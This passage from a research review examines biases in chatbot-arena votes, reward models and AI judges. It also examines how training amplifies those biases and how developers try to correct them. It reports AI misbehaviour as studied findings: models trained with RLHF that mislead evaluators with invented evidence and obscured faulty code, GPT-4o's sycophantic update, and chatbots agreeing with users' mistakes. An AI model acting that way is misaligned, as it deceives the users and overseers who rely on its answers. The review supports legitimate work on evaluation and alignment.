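The result also depends on which features the researchers include. In the French votes, answers with more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning when the formula contained only formatting features. After Zilinskas and colleagues added length and measures of language, the figure fell to 11%. Answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds of winning, but Chatbot Arena's four features do not cover vocabulary. With all the features included, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking.

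Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the formatting analysis, it was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after one question but only 7% higher odds after several. Visitors may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of each model's answers. But they also chose whether to continue, so longer conversations may have involved different questions or more careful people.

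### Current adjustments on Arena

Arena uses the same method for other biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models in March 2026. Arena found that visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, it added a term for each bias to its formula and began counting these votes.

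The correction for position is easier to defend than a correction for length, because being on the left does not make an answer better. The correction for company is less clearly justified, because a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly, which some users would count as quality.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) also tried to adjust for emotional tone by adding the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the style features. Chen, Chiang and Li warn that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated. The adjustment could therefore penalize a model for being helpful as well as for being cheerful.

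### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score that ranked second. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model it released for download. After criticism, LMArena published a large sample of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked far lower.

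The experimental version still appears in an example ranking that LMArena published with its *Arena-Rank* code. It scores 1067, between a preview of Grok 3 at 1071 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061.

The case shows that a developer can submit a version that suits an arena's voters better than the one the public gets. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from style, because the two versions were different models whose answers presumably differed in content too. Researchers could have isolated the effect of style by rewriting the experimental version's answers more plainly, without changing their claims, and asking people to compare the originals with the rewrites. Style control could have adjusted for answer length and formatting, but not for a playful personality.

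Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again.

Developers may still test several unreleased versions anonymously before choosing one to release. Arena marks scores from these tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. This guards against lucky scores, but developers can still choose the version whose style voters like best, and that advantage would persist in the new votes.

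### Citations in Search Arena

Chatbots that search the web usually cite their sources. Citations suggest that a chatbot has done research, and they let readers check it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations relate to votes. They added a section for search-based models to Chatbot Arena and collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. As in style control, they added answer features to the Bradley–Terry model.

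Answers with more citations won more often. Citation count had a weight of 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an equally strong rival would win about 55% of the time. Length had a weight of 0.334 across all questions but only 0.156 when people wanted to look up a fact, such as a date or a name, so extra text seems to matter less for those questions.

The researchers next tested whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split the answers into claims, read the cited pages, and judge whether each page supported the claim. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

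Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This is plausible, because voters can't tell the difference unless they open the pages. Even a careful reader might have missed the problem in some cases, because the irrelevant source was on a related subject or the claim differed only subtly from what the page said.

But the votes don't prove that irrelevant citations themselves win votes. An answer with many citations also tends to make many claims, and voters may have liked the extra information. A model that searches more widely may also write a better answer while picking up more irrelevant pages. The non-significant result for contradicting citations doesn't show that voters are indifferent to them, since a sample of 800 conversations may be too small to detect a real effect.

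Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles were often too broad for the question or, for recent news, out of date. If so, the apparent preference for certain sources partly reflects reasonable judgments of content.

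In a separate test, the researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search in the ordinary arena against the same model without search. They turned off its citations so they would not sway voters. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties. The researchers could have measured how much citations changed the votes by showing them to a random half of the voters.

### What a regression on votes cannot show

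Suppose that longer answers win more often, even after a regression has adjusted for which models wrote them. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The extra length makes the answer better. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one that leaves it out, and more useful.
- Length accompanies quality without causing it. A model that understands a question well may solve it correctly and also have more to say about it.
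- Length imitates quality. The extra text is padding, but the answer looks thorough to someone who reads it quickly.

Formatting raises the same problem as length. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow or make a poor answer look organized, and the regression could produce the same weight in either case. With Chatbot Arena's length weight of 0.249, style control would lower a model's score by about 43 Elo points if its answers were one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. That correction would be fair if the extra text were padding, but would unfairly lower the score if the text were useful. Developers face the same risk when they correct a reward model's scores for length.

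LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question. If a model works through the question step by step, its answer is longer and more likely to be right. The regression's estimate of the length effect may then include votes that the answer received because it was correct.

Another problem is how the regression separates style from strength. Each model has its own strength term, which absorbs whatever stays the same across its answers, so the weight for length comes mainly from cases where a model writes more or less than usual. Style control then uses that weight to adjust for lasting differences between models. The weight may not suit a model that writes long answers to everything, because a model that only occasionally writes a long answer may do so when the question needs one.

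A model's adjusted score still includes the effects of any features that the researchers did not measure. If a model sounds unusually confident and voters reward this, the benefit stays in its score. Differences in delivery would also remain. If Compar:IA had replayed one model's answers much more often than others', the lost votes would have made that model look weaker, even after an adjustment for length and formatting.

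For these reasons, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings. The gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on the adjustment, without implying that either ranking is the true one. Votes for the less stylish answer can also help test reward models. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built such a test from Arena's data.

An arena would have to vary style at random to isolate its effect, as Compar:IA did by accident with delivery. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. The simplest trial would remove bold and heading formatting from a random half of answers, because this leaves every word in place. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that this change would affect votes more after a single question than in a longer conversation. Length is harder to test because someone has to decide what can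 be cut from an answer without losing anything useful.

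## Tests of reward models with matched pairs of answers

Votes reflect many influences at once, but a reward model trained on them is easier to examine because researchers can use it to score any text they choose. They can then check whether the model reproduces the raters' bias, amplifies it or has a bias that the raters lack.

### How a matched-pair test works

Researchers have the reward model score both answers in each matched pair and count how often the one with the feature scores higher. They then compare this rate with how often people choose that answer when asked to pick between the same two.

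Researchers can delete bold formatting directly, but for most other features they ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite can also fix typos or smooth the prose. A method called RATE accounts for these extra changes by rewriting twice. The language model adds the feature to the original answer, then removes it from the result. Researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

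These tests usually report how often the answer with the feature scores higher, which is a poor measure of the bias's size. If a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any answer with a list, that answer will score higher in every matched pair, because the two answers are otherwise the same. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 means that raters would choose the answer with the list about 52% of the time.

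### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to test the effects of length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research.

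The researchers tested three chatbots as judges and four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, and each pair received three judgments. They could declare a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing. Most were paid participants who had passed a test for AI annotation work, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

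On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed least about structure (12.6%) and most about jargon and vagueness (over 50% each). The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon less than half the time (47.5%), but still much more often than people did (20.9%). They chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The chatbot judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

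Some of the 39.4% may reflect disagreement among people. Individual votes matched the majority 71.9% of the time on the length pairs and 74.1% on the flattery pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would match their majority 75% of the time on average, because at least two of them always agree, though votes for a tie would lower that figure. A second human panel might therefore have disagreed with the first on these features almost as often as the reward models did. But random votes would pull people's preference for long answers toward 50%, so they can't explain why it was as low as 33.7%.

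The panel may also have judged more carefully than the raters who produced the training data. Someone who has to explain a choice may notice padding that a hurried rater would mistake for thoroughness. The habits of hurried raters might therefore still explain what the reward models favored, even though the conscious preferences of careful raters don't.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. The structured answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The jargon result suggests that the reward models learned a preference for jargon from the labels, one that the panel would have rejected. In ordinary data, technical terms may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons. The researchers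 also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers.

Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models may amplify small patterns in the training data. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the training data and 89.5% in the matched pairs, but this increase is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference exactly could produce the same increase, because it picks the higher-scoring answer however small the difference. A better test would measure the gap between the two answers' scores. A 65.5% share of votes corresponds to a gap of 0.64, so a much larger gap would show that the model had amplified the bias.

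At least one of the five features, vagueness, involves content as well as presentation. The vague answers mentioned more topics and explained each one less, so a reward model that scores them higher is making an error about content.

### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model score answers higher for using a format, either bold text or lists. They removed every example containing that format from UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the format. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per format.

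| Biased pairs added | Bold text wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the 0.70% was at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough because the rest of the data contained no evidence about the format. In the Bradley–Terry formula, Δcue is 0 when neither answer has bold text, so such pairs have no direct influence on β. Only the added pairs influenced it directly, and the bold answer won in all of them. A larger β always fits such data better, so only the limits of training keep it from growing.

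Biased votes would have less effect in ordinary data. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pairs in which only one answer has bold text, and the bold answer wins half of them. Adding 500 pairs that the bold answer always wins would raise its share to about 55%, which corresponds to a β of only 0.18. The experiment shows that the number of votes involving a cue matters more than the size of the dataset. A few hundred votes could therefore determine the weight of a cue that appears in very few answers, but the experiment doesn't show that a few careless raters could bias any large dataset.

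Natural data can produce equally lopsided results. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in the training data, the reward model preferred the version with bold text in 89.0% of matched pairs and the version with lists in 92.5%. Yet in a public version of UltraFeedback, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones, and bold text appears in 3.2% and 2.6%. An AI model supplied those labels, so the bias did not come directly from human raters. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, the gap was similar for lists (38.8% against 31.7%) and larger for bold text (7.6% against 4.5%).

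### Confident and hedged wording

Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook errors in assertive answers. Reward models also respond to how certain an answer sounds, mostly by penalizing doubt. Zhou and colleagues had found slightly more hedges in rejected answers than in chosen ones. They also tested the public reward model trained on the same data, giving it trivia questions followed by the opening of a reply. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

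Raters had the same order of preference, so the reward model seems to have learned the direction of their bias, and it may have greatly exaggerated its size. Taken at face value, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, whereas the difference in their actual choices was only about 9%. However, the openings contained no answer, and a reward model trained on complete replies may give extreme scores to fragments.

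Later tests used complete answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when identical answers carried different confidence scores, reward models consistently favored the version with the higher score, whether the test data marked the answer as good or bad.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared answers introduced by "The answer is" with answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using questions with known answers. They argue that a capable reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models they tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Four of the five models were near the top of a leading benchmark,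 so the flaw is not limited to old systems.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced the test set JudgeBiasBench in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model then removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one, so that the cue favored the worse answer. In their simplest illustration, the worse answer states that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater than 0.9. A stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the share of correct judgments that became wrong after the rewriting, for the most and least resistant of seven reward models.

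| Cue added to the worse answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| Greater length | 12.5% | 38.2% |
| Assertive wording | 6.3% | 28.1% |
| Emotional tone | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| Citations or appeals to authority | 3.5% | 12.4% |

Assertive wording affected the reward models' judgments less than formatting did. A model's accuracy on the original pairs did not predict how often the cues changed its judgments. Two models were almost equally accurate on those pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but across all the cues, one changed 23.3% of its correct judgments and the other 11.4%.

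These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat, because rewriting an answer can change a close judgment by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the chatbots tested as judges, switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The researchers did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, so the results can't show whether the models were more easily misled than human raters would be.

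*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compares how people and AI judges decide whether a reply is correct when they have a reference answer. People were right 87.3% of the time with plain or confident wording and 87.0% with hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct replies when the wording was plain, but only 73.7% when it was hedged. The human test had only nine participants, who had little reason to rely on tone because they had the reference answers. The human results suggest that people can ignore hedges when they know the answer, but they rarely know it when they supply preference data.

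### AI judges of speech

AI judges that listen to recordings can respond to the voice as well as the words. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on speech quality in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. Five compared pairs of clips, and the sixth was a reward model that scored one clip at a time. The researchers tested loudness by raising a clip's volume by 6 decibels and changing nothing else. They tested wording by having the same synthetic voice read a simple sentence and a richer one with the same meaning. For emotion, they used recordings of people saying the same sentence in different moods.

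They also played 60 of the pairs to 15 listeners, who gave 449 judgments. The table counts ties as half a win.

| Preferred version | Listeners | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% |
| Richer wording | 55% | 71% |
| Happy rather than neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad rather than neutral | 22% | 40% |

The loudness result looks like a bias that the judges share with people, but the panel heard only 12 loudness pairs. The reward model did not show the same preference. It gave quieter clips lower scores but did not give louder clips higher ones.

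Richer wording is the clearest case of a judge giving a feature more weight than people do. The listeners' preference for it was too small to distinguish from chance. To test whether the judges favored longer clips, Huo and colleagues added silence to the simple version or repeated its words. Neither change made the judges choose it more often. Telling one judge to ignore length barely changed its preference for the richer version, from 70.1% to 69.5%.

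The difference between judges and listeners on happy speech is harder to interpret. Several judges were strongly influenced by which clip came first, so the researchers tested both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picked the first clip would therefore score exactly 50%. Insensitivity to how the clips sounded would explain why the judges were closer to 50% than listeners on loudness, sadness and happiness. But it would not alone explain why three of the five judges significantly favored happy speech, choosing it 55% to 60% of the time.

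The type of rating also affected whether a bias appeared. One judge gave the louder and original clips identical scores when it rated them separately, but favored the louder clip 59% of the time in direct comparisons. The judges' written explanations did little to identify the cause. One judge that favored louder clips wrote about naturalness and prosody and never used words such as "loud" or "volume".

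This study concerned how speech sounds, not whether an answer is good. A developer could extend it by having a speech reward model score the same answer at two volumes and asking listeners which version is more helpful.

### Biases that raters did not supply

Some biases in reward models come from developers' attempts to correct other biases. Fein and colleagues gave reward models short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words, along with incorrect ones. An older reward model favored the long solutions. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalized length so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long right one. Zhang and colleagues found that one reward model favored lists in 68.5% of matched pairs, and in 84% after further training meant to reduce other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution*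 (2026) examines how correcting one bias can shift the pressure to another.

Other preferences may come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that the models inherit differences in values this way. Reward models may inherit preferences about style too. After Zhang and colleagues deleted every example of bold text, their reward model still favored it slightly (57.5%), and the chatbot they had built the model from already used a lot of it.

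Matched pairs can only test features that someone has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore automated the search. They found that a leading reward model often favored answers with redundant spacing, a feature few people would have thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter filter, keeping a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with a human choice and its scores changed when researchers edited the feature.

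### Cues that never reach the reward model

None of these tests varied a delay, the pace at which text appears, or a face or body. A text-only reward model can't detect these cues, but it can still learn from labels the cues influenced.

If a cue is unrelated to the text, as with Compar:IA's randomly replayed answers, it mostly adds noise. If it correlates with a feature of the text, the reward model can learn to reward or penalize that feature instead. Long answers, for example, usually take longer to finish. Suppose that raters don't care about length but dislike waiting, so that finishing later lowers an answer's score by 0.4. If the longer of two equally good answers finishes later in three quarters of pairs and sooner in the rest, it will win about 45% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will learn a penalty of about 0.2 for length.

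A model's writing style could likewise stand in for a cue that the reward model can't see. If one chatbot is slow, or has an unpleasant voice in the app where people rate it, its answers will lose votes, and a reward model may learn to give lower rewards to text that reads like that chatbot's. Fein and colleagues found that reward models do respond to such styles. They correlated rewards with how much more typical each answer was of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They could also reflect real differences in quality, and the study did not examine how the answers had been delivered.

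Embodiment could bias a reward model when developers combine ratings from different products. Suppose users of an app with an animated character score every answer higher because they like the character. Its answers are short and conversational because it speaks them aloud. If developers pool these pointwise ratings with ratings from a text chatbot and turn them into pairs, the short, conversational answers will win more often, and the reward model will learn to favor that style in written answers too.

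A matched-pair test could detect the resulting preference for short answers but couldn't show that a face had caused it. To find the cause, developers would need to record how each rater received the answer and check whether the preference disappears when they train only on comparisons with the same delivery.

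## What training does with the bias, and what corrections do

Reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and the updated chatbot writes each new batch of answers. If the reward model slightly overrates a confident tone, confident answers score slightly too high in every batch. If each round multiplied the odds of a confident answer by 1.05, a hundred rounds would multiply them by about 131.

The penalty for drifting from the original model, which has strength λ, limits this growth. In the ideal case, training reweights the original model's answers by e^(reward/λ). If answers with and without a cue otherwise score the same, a reward bonus of b for the cue multiplies the odds of using it by e^(b/λ). The table uses a bonus of 0.5, which corresponds to an answer with the cue winning 62% of votes against an equally good answer without it.

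| Answers with the cue before training | After, if λ = 1 | After, if λ = 0.25 | After, if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |

Through training, a mild preference among raters can turn an occasional habit into the chatbot's normal style. But training won't introduce a cue that the chatbot never uses, however large the reward for it.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by having the chatbot write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). If 10% of answers sound confident and all the answers are otherwise equal, the best of 16 will sound confident 81% of the time, however small a bonus the reward model gives for confidence.

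### When biased labels change behavior

Real answers also differ in quality, which makes the outcome harder to predict. In the ideal case, training makes a behavior more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(reward/λ) is higher among the original chatbot's answers that show the behavior than among those that don't (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

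When λ is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When λ is small, a few very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose that every plain answer gets a reward of 0.5, while 99% of confident answers get 0 and 1% get 5. The confident answers have the lower average, so training with λ = 5 makes them rarer, but training with λ = 1 makes them more common because of the few that get 5.

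The difference in reward comes from votes on pairs in which only one answer shows the behavior. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average difference equals the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over these pairs, where p is the share of raters who choose the answer with the behavior. This average can be negative even when answers with the behavior win most of the votes. Suppose that confident answers get 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the confident answer is so bad that it gets only 1%. Confident answers then win 54% of the votes overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower, and gentle training would make the chatbot less confident.

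Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

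The proof covers any feature of an answer that the chatbot can vary, including confident wording, emojis and bold text. It doesn't apply directly to a voice or delay that an app adds afterwards, because the chatbot can't vary those. The 30–40% figure concerns agreement with false claims, which is a matter of content, so it doesn't carry over to presentation cues. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training. Still, it gives developers an easy check before training. They can sample answers from the original chatbot, sort them into two groups by cue, and compare the averages.

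### Training without enough information to judge answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after the model has been trained with RLHF. The models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, are long out of date, but people still cite the result.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. These limits applied to the people who evaluated the models, not to the raters whose judgments trained them.

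For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
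|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' own accuracy. The reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Faulty programs became harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often. Most of these changes are in content, so the experiment measures persuasiveness in general rather than presentation effects alone.

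*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems with that paper's training. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they couldn't reliably reward correct answers.

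Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with arena votes, using full stories and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but went back to incomplete stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retrained only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

Their results greatly weaken the case that ordinary RLHF made these models misleading. The original experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, where the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. Raters who can't check the facts may create a similar situation.

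### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI suspects that the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy and believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

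Changing the weights of two reward signals can make training encourage agreeable answers that it used to discourage, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for an agreeable answer by 0.3 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, being agreeable lowers the combined reward by 0.22. If the two have equal weight, it raises the combined reward by 0.10.

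OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the new model. Its other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user signals. Such trials partly use thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, so they can share the bias of the training signal.

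OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Without a comparison run that left out the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, nobody can tell how much those ratings contributed.

### Ways to correct the reward

Developers who already have biased preference data can try to correct the reward instead of collecting new votes. The simplest method is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. It doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, a problem that style control also has with arena votes.

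Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behavior more common. It is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in their condition. If every confident answer gets an undeserved 0.5 and the answers are otherwise equal, the penalty is 0.5. They have not tested this penalty in training. The penalty requires software that reliably recognizes the behavior, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

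Other methods change the reward model. Its last layer, the reward head, turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN (2024) trains two heads, one to capture length and one to capture quality apart from length, then discards the length head before training the chatbot. This requires retraining the reward model.

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. In the version by Huang and colleagues (2025), developers fit a smooth curve to scores plotted against answer length, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. An answer then gets credit only for scoring above others of similar length. Fein and colleagues instead find and remove the direction in the model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones.

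Most of these methods require developers to name the bias in advance. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced, chooses among several corrections for each new dataset:

1. It learns to recognize features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy from ordinary pairs of answers and from rewrites that change one feature.
2. For each feature, it works out how to edit the reward head so that the score depends less on that feature. It limits the strength of the edit so that accuracy on a separate set of preferences doesn't fall too far.
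3. On a new dataset, it ranks the features by how closely they track the scores and how much each edit would change those scores. It then applies the top few edits. It doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models. The table shows how often, on average, the models gave the preferred answer the higher score.

| Test | Original | After BiasReducer |
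|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The gains are large, but on the arena votes the corrected models still did little better than chance. All three tests also use pairs in which style favors the worse or losing answer. A reward model that unfairly penalized attractive style could do well on them, so the tests can't distinguish a good correction from an excessive one.

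The researchers therefore also trained two small chatbots with the original and edited versions of one of the reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 331 words with the original reward and 285 with the edited one, while their quality score rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama 3.2 3B, length fell from 318 to 291 words and quality stayed about the same (4.02 and 4.01). Both chatbots became less sycophantic. These results are better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, but the scores for quality, verbosity and sycophancy don't show whether the chatbots became more confident or less factually accurate.

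### A length penalty with side effects

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for one bias can push training toward another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each version four times with different random seeds.

They then asked the chatbots 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. They also asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects.

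| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The stronger penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The probability that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty appears to have caused the damage. MMLU accuracy held up, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

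Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedges because hedges take up words. Matched-pair tests found that reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping the hedges would raise the reward in two ways. But the researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the chatbot refused more questions.

The chatbot became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

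The experiment shows that a correction can have its intended effect and still make a chatbot worse, but it covered only one chatbot with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A stated probability is also different from an assertive tone, so the experiment doesn't show that penalizing length makes answers sound more assertive.

A length penalty might also encourage models to endorse people who are in the wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

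### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The correction's effect depends on the chatbot they later train, and the fixed set doesn't show how that chatbot writes.

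In the proof's example, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality. The reward model adds the three together, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test set, so the correction appears to remove length and leave the other two unchanged.

In a chatbot's own answers, though, the features may go together. If its longer answers are usually better, a reward for length also raises quality, and removing that reward lowers it. In the example, the correction changes average quality by −r/λ, where r is the correlation between length and quality in the chatbot's original answers. The same formula applies to confidence. Four chatbots can therefore have four outcomes, although every result on the test set is identical:

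| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

"Substitution" here means any change in another irrelevant feature, including a decrease, when quality doesn't improve. Confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment, which would fit this example if the chatbot's shorter answers were more confident than its longer ones.

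A test that only counts correct rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way. But training depends on reward/λ, so the chatbot will train as if λ had doubled.

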